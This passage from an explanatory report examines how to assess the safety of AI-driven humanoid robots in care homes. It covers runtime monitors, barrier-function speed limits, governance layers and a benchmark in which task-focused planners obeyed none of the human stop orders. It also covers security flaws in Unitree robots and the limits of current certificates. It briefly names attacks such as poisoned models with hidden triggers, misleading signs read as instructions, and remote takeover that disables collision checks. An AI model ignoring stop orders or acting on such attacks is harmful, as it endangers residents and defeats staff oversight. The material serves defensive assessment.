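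A high score is evidence only that this version of the model usually gives acceptable responses to this kind of question. It does not give a failure rate per hour, because the mix of test scenes differs from the mix of situations in a care home. The test also leaves out most of the robot, so ER 2 could correctly decide to stop and the VLA, the balance controller or a dirty camera lens could still cause an accident.

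Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because none is a perfect barrier. The usage terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tell users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A care home should ask which planner its robot uses and whether the terms allow the intended task, however well the planner scores.

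The home can also choose tasks that depend less on the model's judgement. It could approve the robot for carrying linen and keep all medicine in a locked trolley it cannot open. The separate checks on the robot's movements would still have to work, but nobody would need to show that the model gets 10,000 medicine requests right.

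## Checking the robot's actions while it runs

Testing alone cannot show that a VLA's dangerous mistakes are rare enough, so a maker also has to limit the harm those mistakes can do. In a layered design, the VLA only proposes actions. A runtime monitor, separate from the main controller, checks each proposal and accepts it, alters it or stops the robot. The monitor can be much simpler than the VLA. For example, it can be a program that compares the robot's speed with a limit. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network, and it stays the same when the maker retrains the VLA.

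In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that safety rules are hard to audit or adapt when developers embed them in a model's prompts or in individual skills. With a separate layer of rules, a care home could lower a speed limit without retraining the robot.

### One command, three layers

Suppose a member of staff tells the robot, "Bring the tray to room 4." The planner divides this into steps such as gripping the tray, walking down the corridor, knocking and setting the tray down. Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, proposes that the model submit each step as an Action Proposal Contract, a structured form with ten fields. For the walk to room 4, it might look like this:

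| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task intent | Deliver lunch to the resident of room 4 |
| Skill identifier | Walk a mapped route with a tray |
| Target state | Standing outside room 4 |
| Preconditions | Tray gripped, lid closed, route clear |
| Constraints | At most 0.36 m/s near people, no other rooms |
| Time-to-live | 500 ms |
| State confidence | Certainty about the positions of robot and tray |
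| Authority level | Execute if verified |
| Fallback policy | Stop, hold the tray level, call staff |
| Audit identifier | Proposal number, model version, site |

The time-to-live, for which 500 ms is Ando's own example, keeps the robot from acting on an outdated proposal.

Software first checks the form against the home's **task rules**, such as which rooms the robot may enter and who may send it there. Because the form has a fixed structure, a tester can check systematically that the software applies each rule correctly. Passing this check doesn't show that the form's entries are true. If the planner confuses two trays, the form can comply with every rule and the robot will still deliver the wrong meal.

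**Geometric and speed limits** apply once the robot is walking. Many times a second, a filter compares the intended movement with a map and the measured positions of people, then slows or redirects the robot if necessary. An engineer can prove mathematically that the filter maintains a set minimum distance, provided that the measurements are accurate and the robot responds as expected, which only physical tests can check.

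**The low-level safety function** stops the robot when a safety-rated sensor detects someone too close, whatever task the robot is doing. An assessor can calculate the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) for the sensor and the logic and assign them a Performance Level. On a walking robot, that rating does not cover the legs, which have to carry out the stop.

Ando gives the layers different authority. Software in the cloud may propose plans but cannot directly stop the robot. A computer on site approves, rejects or modifies them. The robot itself has final control over moving and stopping, so it could still stop if the home's network failed. Ando reports no experiment and does not claim that the contract makes a VLA certifiable.

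### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, the oldest of the main techniques, pairs a capable but poorly verified controller with a simpler, trusted one. It switches to the trusted controller before the robot reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

How early the robot must switch to its fallback depends on how long the fallback takes. If the fallback took 1.3 seconds, like the slowest Siemens stop, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s towards a visitor approaching at 1 m/s would have to switch when they were about 2 m apart, plus a margin for sensing errors.

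A walking robot lacks the trusted controller that Simplex requires, because its fallback is usually to stand still using the same unrated balance controller. The stoppability monitors described earlier could help decide when to switch to the fallback, but the one developed with Siemens currently only alerts a human operator, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*.

### Control barrier functions

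A control barrier function limits the robot's movement gradually, where Simplex replaces the controller all at once. It starts from a number, h, that is zero or positive whenever the robot is in a safe state. For a robot approaching a visitor, with x the distance between them and d the smallest acceptable distance:

h = x − d

The filter allows only movements that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

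The left side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes, and α is a positive constant the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the robot starts with a positive margin and the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive, so the robot never crosses the boundary.

If the visitor stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

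v ≤ α(x − d)

If the visitor also walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit drops to α(x − d) − w. The table uses d = 0.5 m and α = 1 per second.

| Distance to visitor | Speed limit, visitor standing still | Speed limit, visitor approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | Back away at 0.3 m/s |

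If the VLA requests 0.8 m/s when a stationary visitor is 1 m away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. It leaves requests below 0.5 m/s unchanged. With many joints and obstacles, the filter solves a small optimization problem in every cycle to find the permitted movement closest to the one the VLA requested. These limits only maintain distance, so the robot would also need the lower speed limits for contact.

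The proof depends on several assumptions that a care home can easily violate:

- **The filter runs often enough.** Suppose it checked only once per VLA plan, every 1.6 seconds. A robot allowed 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m would travel 0.8 m before the next check and end up 20 cm from the visitor.
- **The robot can slow down as required.** Following the limit at 0.5 m/s takes a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². A robot in the middle of a step may not manage that.
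- **The distance is correct.** If the sensor overestimates it by 20 cm, the robot may come within 30 cm of the visitor while the filter calculates that the margin is intact.
- **A safe movement exists.** A robot with an approaching visitor in front and a wheelchair behind may have no permitted movement left.

### Formal rules on plans

Distances and speeds cannot express a rule such as "knock before entering". Engineers can write rules of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Three rules for the care home might be:

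- always (not carrying medicine)
- (not in room 4) until (knocked on door 4)
- always (person on floor → staff alerted within 30 seconds)

A program can check a proposed plan against the first two rules before the robot moves, and reject a plan that would take the robot straight from the corridor into the room. It can also check the robot's record of events during the task. The check is exact, but only for the symbols in the rule. Someone still has to show that "knocked" is true only when the robot has knocked loudly enough for the resident to hear.

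RoboGuard, a two-stage guardrail for robots directed by language models, checks plans before execution. Qin and colleagues cite results in which it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. A rate of one in 40 would still be far too high for a robot that carried out dozens of tasks a day and often received unsafe requests.

### The runtime governance experiment

Qin and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a "runtime governance layer". It allows or blocks the robot's use of a skill, limits values such as force and speed, monitors execution and manages recovery from failures. A person can approve actions, interrupt them or take over.

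The layer was tested only in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. The tasks included moving between waypoints, handling fragile objects, and fetching and delivering items. In half the trials the robot attempted something unauthorized, such as entering a forbidden zone, and in the other half something went wrong during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The table compares the layer with five alternatives.

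| Method | Unauthorized actions blocked | Violations detected during execution | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style guardrail | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

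The AutoRT-style filter screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution". Qin and colleagues built their own versions of AutoRT's filter and RoboGuard because the original code was not public.

The blocking results suggest that a good check before execution is enough to catch most forbidden requests. But such a check cannot respond to a visitor who steps into the corridor a minute later, so the two filters detected nothing during execution. The test design guaranteed this result, since neither version included a monitor.

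The 61.3% is also weak evidence of how often a real camera or scanner would detect a violation. The researchers set the simulated monitor's probability of noticing one at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment, and these average 60%. The experiment therefore shows only what the layer does after it detects a problem.

The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, mostly because three of the four environment settings were designed not to check for people. A care home would use the fourth setting, which is meant for spaces shared with people. An installer who left the robot in testing mode would turn off the check that residents need most, so an assessor should verify the setting as well as the software.

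The layer rejected no legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear boundary between allowed and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use. Checking the rules took less than a millionth of a second, so for a walking robot, delays in sensing and stopping matter much more.

The design has two limitations for humanoids. It relies on separate, labelled skills, such as "grasp object", while many VLAs output movements directly. For those models, the layer could check the planner's requests but would need something like a barrier function to check the movements. The design also halts all actions if the governance layer crashes, but a walking robot must keep its balance controller running during the halt.

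### EmbodiedGovBench

After building such a layer, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) created *EmbodiedGovBench* to measure what it adds. The benchmark has 125 scenarios in a household simulator, with 25 each for unauthorized actions, changing conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades and human intervention. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the use of permitted skills, recovery, safe upgrades and accountability. The middle columns of the table come from the scenarios on unauthorized actions and human intervention.

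| System | Overall score | Unauthorized share of skill calls | Human interventions obeyed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that pursues only task success | 0.577 | 34.1% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Code-as-Policies-style planner | 0.636 | 34.1% | 40% | 88.0% |
| SayCan-style planner | 0.723 | 4.7% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Planner with governance checks | 0.944 | 0% | 100% | 69.6% |

Three of the systems complete almost the same share of tasks but differ widely in how they handle forbidden actions. The SayCan-style planner mostly avoids them because it rates unfamiliar actions as unlikely to succeed, so training the robot on more skills could remove this protection.

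Governance checks reduced task completion by 20 percentage points, but some of that drop reflects correct behavior, because a robot that obeys an order to stop leaves its task unfinished. Excluding the scenarios on human intervention, the governed planner completed 74% of tasks and the planner that pursued only task success completed 87%, a difference of 13 points. Some scenarios also had conflicting rules, so no action could satisfy every rule.

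Qin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the governed planner, and used simplified imitations of SayCan and Code as Policies. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real deployments. For the care home, the individual tests are more useful than the overall score, particularly the test of whether the robot stops when a staff member tells it to.

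### What a monitor cannot fix

A monitor can respond only to what it senses. If the VLA commanded the robot to walk too close to someone once every 100 hours, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in 10,000 of those commands to meet the PL d limit, the same requirement as for the medicine requests.

Even this calculation assumes that the VLA and the monitor fail independently. If they share a camera, glare may hide a visitor from both. A laser scanner would help because it fails in different ways, though one mounted at ankle height could miss an outstretched arm.

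Some of the home's most important rules are also difficult to state formally. "Do not frighten the resident" could be turned into measurable limits, such as approaching slowly, from the front and after speaking, but a robot could follow all of them and still frighten a resident with dementia who wakes to find it beside the bed. Another learned model could judge whether an action is frightening, as AutoRT does with a language model that reviews proposed tasks. That model may be a worthwhile extra safeguard, but it would need the same kind of testing as the model it checks, and it lacks the simplicity that justified a separate monitor.

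False alarms can make even an accurate monitor impractical. Suppose the robot has 200 encounters with people a day, two of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous encounters and wrongly stops the robot in 5% of the harmless ones would stop it about 12 times a day, and about ten of those stops would be unnecessary. Residents would wait longer for lunch, each stop would carry some risk of a fall, and staff might start to ignore the warnings. An assessor should therefore ask for the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

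Finally, a veto cannot prevent harm caused by inaction. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire can block the way out, and one that finds a resident on the floor has to call someone. The rule about alerting staff within 30 seconds shows how to state such a duty. If the planner does not alert staff in time, a simple timer can trigger the alert instead. This works only if the robot recognizes that a person is on the floor, and it suits duties with a simple response. A person would still have to lift or treat the resident.

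### What functional-safety guidance allows

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main international guidance on combining AI with safety functions. It is a technical report. As the certification company Nemko explains, that makes it informative guidance with no mandatory requirements, so it neither approves nor prohibits a particular robot. It covers three uses of AI:

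- **Equipment controlled by AI, with conventional safety functions to protect people.** This is the layered design described here. The report discusses both mechanisms for switching and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.
- **AI inside a safety function.** An example would be a learned person detector that triggers the protective stop. ISO/IEC caution that compatibility with functional-safety requirements is hard to demonstrate when the model is neither transparent nor complete. The report offers a three-stage approach for AI that cannot directly meet existing standards.
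- **AI that helps engineers develop a safety function.** The AI may then have no role while the robot is running.

The report also warns that continued learning undermines verification, because the system's behaviour drifts from what testers examined. A maker that uses a learned person detector should therefore keep it unchanged between assessments.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three uses, to be read alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

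For now, the most defensible approach for the care-home robot is to rely on conventional sensors and logic for the rated protective stop, and to treat the task rules and learned detectors as extra, unrated protection. If a maker claims PL d for its "AI safety system", the home should ask which components the rating covers and whether the robot would still stop for a resident if all its learned models were wrong.

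## Securing the robot against intrusion

A speed limit or a protective stop protects residents only if no outsider can change it. If these protections run on networked software, a security flaw is also a physical hazard. An attacker who took over the care-home robot could raise its speed near residents, turn off its collision detection, or crash its balance controller and make the 60 kg robot fall.

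Performance Levels do not cover intrusion, because they measure random component failures, which would be scattered across a fleet. An intruder can exploit the same flaw in many robots at once, and can wait until a resident is within a robot's reach. In the Siemens test cell, anyone who controlled the robot's own computer could make the robot ignore the stop message, even if the light curtain and the fail-safe controller were working correctly.

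### What an attacker can reach

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many planners and VLAs. It sorts risks by whether they start in the model, in the robot's sensing and movement, in the supporting networks, cloud services and suppliers, or in governance, which includes whether anyone can trace a harm to its cause. The attacks in the first five rows below come from studies it cites.

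| What to protect | Example of an attack | Possible effect in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | False lidar signals hide an object | The robot walks into a resident |
| Learned model | Poisoned training data plants a hidden trigger | The robot misbehaves when it sees a certain object |
| Wireless links | A service accepts commands without a login | A stranger steers the robot |
| Cloud services | An intermediary alters messages to and from the planner | The planner never learns of an obstacle |
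| Update channels | A tampered software package steals credentials | An attacker sends commands that look genuine |
| Maintenance access | An open debug port accepts new software | Someone alone with the robot changes its limits |

An attacker can sometimes manipulate a robot without breaking into anything. Many models read text in camera images, so a misleading sign, such as a notice taped to a door in a care home, can act as an instruction.

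Gong and colleagues found that research on the model and the robot's body is growing faster than research on the ecosystem and governance, and that there are few privacy defences. Most defences protect only one part of the system. For example, a monitor can block an unsafe movement but can't repair the poisoned model that keeps generating it. Tests of defences against malicious instructions usually check only whether the model refuses in words, and few studies measure how much a defence reduces the robot's usefulness. Sárosi also lists cybersecurity among the less studied topics in humanoid research.

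Many practical weaknesses are in the neglected ecosystem. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published flaws. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific entries (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. In its own analysis, the group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but it did not count actual attacks.

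### The Unitree disclosures

The best-documented weaknesses in commercial humanoids are in Unitree's robots. Its G1 costs about $20,000 and is common in research laboratories, so it is relatively easy to examine. Another maker's humanoid may have no published flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and two robot dogs. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* attributes the flaw to hard-coded keys, a weak handshake and unsafe command execution. All the robots shared the same keys, so anyone who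 extracted the keys from one robot could use them against the rest.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025. They published after the company stopped replying in July, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release updates soon (Deep News, *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

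The same two researchers also studied the data that the G1 sends out, working with Alias Robotics, a robot security company. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot sent about 4.5 KB of data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The data covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which software services were running. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report on the same work, places the servers in China and describes a second connection that handles updates and receives commands.

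Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1 a surveillance "trojan horse", which goes further than their evidence. They saw the robot's microphones, camera and lidar publish data on its internal network, but could not confirm that sound or images left the robot. The robot's 4.5 KB reports, sent every five minutes, account for only about 0.12 of the roughly 1,030 kilobits per second measured on the main connection. The rest is enough to carry compressed video, but its volume doesn't show what it contains. An assessor would need to record the traffic for longer and identify the rest of it.

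Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest, since the study recommends AI-powered defences of a kind the company develops. But the study describes the G1's security architecture as the most mature the team had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other commercial robots may be even less secure.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published in February by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a hard-coded key that protects Unitree's firmware updates. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree then sold. An unauthorized person could alter an update and the robot would trust it, although there was no public method for getting the altered update into Unitree's delivery process.

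In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in the G1 EDU, the research and education version, after reproducing them on four robots. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) classifies one as path traversal, a failure to control where a program stores a file, and rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the other as missing authentication for a critical function. Either flaw could give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker.

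*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable collision detection and other safety checks. The attack could also spread between robots, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

Unitree responded better than it had in 2025. Its cloud service had been releasing a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. The company fixed this in July, before Laflamme published. It also paid him a $5,000 bounty. However, keys already obtained still worked, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

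Owners had to wait longer for a fix on the robot itself. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version that fixed either flaw (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. G1 EDU users should at least confirm that their robot runs this version or later.

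### Defences to ask for

**Secure boot and signed updates** let the robot check that its software comes from the maker. The maker signs each release with a private key that it never puts on a robot, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. With secure boot, a chip checks the first program to start, and each program then checks the next. Encrypting updates is not a substitute, because anyone who extracts a shared encryption key can alter an update and encrypt it again. The robot should also refuse old releases with known flaws, even if their signatures are valid. These measures don't protect against mistakes in the maker's code, such as those Laflamme found.

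**Unique credentials** can help identify individual robots. They also keep the theft of one robot's key from exposing the whole fleet, but only if the cloud service limits what each key can do. SharkNinja's robot vacuums each had their own certificate, but someone who took the certificate from one vacuum could use it to command others in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics reports that a researcher used this flaw to control a second vacuum he had bought, and could watch live video from models with a camera. SharkNinja fixed the problem in July 2026. Assessors should therefore ask what someone with one robot's credentials could do to other robots.

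**Network separation** limits the damage from a compromised robot. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, relays advice to isolate humanoids from critical networks and restrict their permissions. In the care home, the robot could have its own network with no route to medical records or door locks, and be allowed to contact only approved servers. It would still need a way to call staff. Separation would not stop a visitor from attacking over Bluetooth from the corridor, so the maker should disable wireless setup unless someone presses a button on the robot.

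**A disclosure contact** gives researchers a way to report a flaw to the maker before they publish it. In 2025, researchers published after Unitree stopped replying to them, but in 2026 Unitree closed the cloud flaw about two months after it was reported. A buyer should ask for the maker's past security notices and check that they state which version fixes each flaw.

A stated support period lets buyers know how long a robot will receive security fixes, and the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to state one. A buyer who expects to use the robot for eight years but is promised fixes for three would need to plan to replace it after three years or keep it disconnected for the other five.

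The assessor should also test what happens if these defences fail. With the maker's help, a tester could take full control of the main computer and try to make the robot exceed its speed limit near a dummy or ignore a protective stop. On a wheeled robot, a separate safety controller that the main computer cannot reprogram could still cut the power. On a walking robot, the fail-passive gap becomes a security problem too, because standing depends on software that the tester controls. The tester could probably make the robot fall whatever the safety controller did.

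### Security in ISO 10218-1:2025

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1 added cybersecurity to the safety requirements for industrial robots. In February 2026 the testing company SGS verified DOBOT's CR 30H series of collaborative arms against these requirements at its laboratory in Guangzhou. SGS lists six areas that it covered:

- **Threat modelling and risk assessment:** who might attack the robot, how, and what harm could follow.
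- **Access control and authentication:** who may give it commands, and how it confirms their identity.
- **Secure communication:** whether outsiders can read or alter its messages.
- **Configuration protection:** whether someone can change settings such as speed limits without permission.
- **Ports and interfaces:** which physical and network connections are open.
- **Secure updates:** whether the robot accepts only genuine software.

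A competent check of the areas on SGS's list should have caught several of the Unitree flaws, including the shared keys and the missing authentication. The list omits the maker's cloud accounts, attacks on a learned model, a disclosure contact and a support period, so an assessor using it for the care-home robot would have to add them.

SGS uses the word "certification" in the headline of its announcement, but the document it issued is a Verification of Conformity. The announcement gives no test results and doesn't describe any surveillance of later software versions. SGS also worked with DOBOT to find vulnerabilities and refine the design, which probably improved the arm but makes the check less independent. The CR 30H is a fixed arm, so its passing these checks is weak evidence about a robot that has to balance.

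### The dispute over foreign-made robots

American politicians have focused on where robots come from. In March 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer planned a bill to stop the federal government from buying or operating humanoids made by Chinese companies. They argued that the robots could send data to China or be controlled remotely from there (Reuters, *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots*, 2026). The bill would not restrict consumers or private companies (Fox News, *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*). In July, the House of Representatives passed a separate bill that would ban the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026).

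On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went further and stopped authorizing new foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", a category that includes humanoids and robot dogs. Connected robots need FCC authorization before they can be sold in the United States. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can make exceptions, according to Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*. The rule covers all foreign countries, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it is widely understood to target China.

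Models that the FCC had already approved remain on sale, as DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) notes. They may receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. An American care home that bought one in January 2027 could therefore count on security fixes being allowed for only two years, and would get them only if the maker supplied them.

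Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, dismisses the security concerns as groundless and attributes the Senate bill to anxiety about competition (Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use*). The Unitree flaws show that the robots' security was poor and that the risk of remote control is real, but not that the company or the Chinese government planned to misuse the robots.

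An alternative to country bans is to test every maker's products. Bans don't address flaws in American robots, such as SharkNinja's vacuums. Modern Robotics describes a flaw in another American robot, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and INCIBE reported no fix. The FCC's rule also does not fix foreign robots already in use, but a testing requirement could cover them.

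Security testing is much better at finding careless mistakes than deliberate sabotage. A maker could hide a backdoor that testers miss, or add one in a properly signed update after the test. A government could also order a maker to do so, and a clean test result can't rule that out. Restrictions based on country of origin address this risk more directly, but they also exclude well-secured products. For a care home, testing every robot, wherever it was made, is the better basic requirement. Origin restrictions are best reserved for places such as military bases, where sabotage by a foreign government is a plausible threat.

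As a useful compromise, the Senate bill would let the military and law enforcement agencies study Chinese robots that cannot exchange data with China, a condition a tester can check. The care home could adopt a stricter version for any robot, whoever made it, by blocking all outside connections and installing updates only after an independent check. That would not work for a robot whose planner runs in the maker's cloud.

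## Independent certification and software updates

Few care homes could evaluate the results of stopping trials, contact measurements and security tests themselves. A home can rely on a certifier instead, if the certifier examined the right evidence and the robot still runs the software it was tested with.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It consists of claims, evidence such as test results and calculations, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

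Suppose a maker claims that its robot will not hurt a resident's chest if it walks into them. The evidence might be logs in which the robot never exceeded 0.36 m/s near people. The argument would be that this speed keeps a 60 kg robot within the contact limit for the chest. A reviewer could accept the logs but reject the argument, because the speed limit falls to 0.11 m/s for a resident lying on the floor.

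The top claim for the care-home robot might be: "This model, running software version 4.2, is acceptably safe when it carries linen and meals in this home, where residents may be frail or confused." This claim depends on at least eight others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence a maker could offer | Is there accepted evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The battery, wiring and hot surfaces are safe | Electrical and temperature tests | Yes |
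| The robot detects people and orders a stop in time | PFHD calculation and detection tests | Yes, for conventional safety sensors and logic |
| Its legs carry out the stop without a fall | Stopping trials | **No** |
| Contact does not injure residents | Force and pressure measurements | In part: the limits come from healthy adults |
| A fall does not seriously injure anyone | Tests of padding and fall control | **No** |
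| The learned model does not choose harmful actions | Benchmarks, supervised hours, a runtime monitor | **No** |
| Intruders cannot disable the protections | Security tests | In part: the robot requirements are for industry |
| Updates do not undermine the other claims | Repeated tests | **No** |

If one of these claims fails, so does the top claim. The home can sometimes avoid a difficult claim by changing the robot or the task, for example by choosing a wheeled base or locking the medicine away.

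Agility Robotics is still preparing the safety dossier for Digit 5. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the dossier covers the robot's NVIDIA computer, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. He would say only that the robot's sensors are vision-based. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such details, but buyers must then rely on a certifier who has seen them.

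### What a certifier approves

A certifier reviews the evidence, often runs its own tests, and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, using standards such as ISO/IEC 17025 for test laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies and 17065 for product certifiers. Accreditation covers only listed activities, so a laboratory accredited to test batteries may not be accredited to test walking robots.

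Certificates for robots can apply to quite different things:

- **A component.** NexCOBOT, which makes safety hardware and software for robots, received a functional safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland under IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, according to Computer & Automation. A robot maker that used a certified controller would still have to show that it had connected the controller correctly.
- **A robot.** In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) certified Tally, an autonomous robot that scans supermarket shelves, to UL 3300. This was the company's first certificate for a robot in a public environment.
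- **An application.** Digit's field evaluation, for example, covers only one customer's production line.
- **A development process.** In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified how a research centre of the carmaker Dongfeng manages the development of AI-based vehicle systems. It did not certify a vehicle.

The laboratory that evaluated Digit is a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL), a private laboratory that OSHA recognizes for particular test standards. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* lists six standards that the company says it built Digit to comply with, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. A buyer should ask which of the six the laboratory checked.

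### Certificates issued so far

TÜV Rheinland is the most visible certifier of humanoids. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that the company presented certificates for AGIBOT's A3 Ultra at the Berlin trade fair in September 2026, and had already tested and certified other AGIBOT models. UL Solutions opened its first laboratory for commercial and service robots in August 2025, near Seoul. The laboratory tests robots for homes, shops, restaurants, schools and public spaces (UL Solutions, 2025).

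The table gives the scope of the certificates and approvals that makers and certifiers have announced for humanoids and some comparable robots.

| Robot | Issued by | Announced scope | Main limit for the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT A3 Ultra humanoid | TÜV Rheinland | Radio equipment; electrical, mechanical and functional safety | No standard or Performance Level named |
| AiMOGA Mornine humanoid | TÜV Rheinland | Machinery safety, radio equipment, cybersecurity and data protection | No rating for a stop |
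| Agility Digit humanoid | An NRTL | One customer's site | Different site and people |
| Simbe Tally shelf scanner | UL Solutions | UL 3300 | Does not carry meals or need to balance |
| ExRobotics ExR-2.5 | UL Solutions | Remotely operated robot for explosive environments | Different hazards |
| XYZ Robotics RockyOne | TÜV Rheinland | EU machinery rules, for a robot that unloads trailers | Industrial machine |
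| Mantis MR-1 arm | SGS Fimko | ISO 10218-1; ISO 13849-1 at PL d | Industrial arm that doesn't walk |
| DOBOT CR 30H arms | SGS | Cybersecurity parts of ISO 10218-1:2025 | No assessment of physical safety |

The number of certificates is a poor guide to how thoroughly a certifier examined a robot's physical safety. AiMOGA advertises three for its Mornine robot, but only the machinery certificate deals mainly with physical injury. The company's announcement, carried in RoboticsTomorrow's *World's First* (2025), lists tests of the structure, power modules, lidar, communications and operating systems. It also includes rules on hazardous substances and electronic waste, which matter for sale in Europe but don't address the risk of the robot falling on someone. JawaPos' *Mornine Robot Humanoid Pertama yang Punya 3 Sertifikasi Uni Eropa* reports that Mornine already works in car dealerships in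 Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, so the missing information about falls concerns the public as well as factory workers.

### Why the Mantis certificate does not carry over

The Mantis MR-1 has one of the most clearly described certificates. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes an industrial arm with a 5 kg payload, a 900 mm reach and a top speed of 10 m/s. All 47 of its safety functions are certified to PL d, and it works without a fence because it detects approaching objects and adjusts its speed.

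At ten metres per second, the MR-1 moves at about 12 times the speed at which a 5 kg arm is allowed to strike a person's chest, so it has to detect people and slow down before it touches them. Brakes can then hold a fixed arm's joints with the power off, but a walking robot would depend on its balance controller, which has no safety rating.

The arm's surroundings are also easier to assess than a humanoid's. With a reach of 0.9 m, the arm covers at most about 2.5 m² of floor, which an installer can study once. A humanoid's surroundings change as it moves from room to room, and its sensors sway with each step. The certificate covers only Part 1 of ISO 10218, so even a factory would have to assess the MR-1's tool, task and surroundings separately under Part 2.

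Mantis's chief executive, Gerry Vannuffelen, says the detection technology can work on robots "in any form". If that is true, a humanoid maker could use the technology to support a claim that its robot detects people in time. The maker would still need safety evidence covering the robot's legs, falls and learned model.

### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

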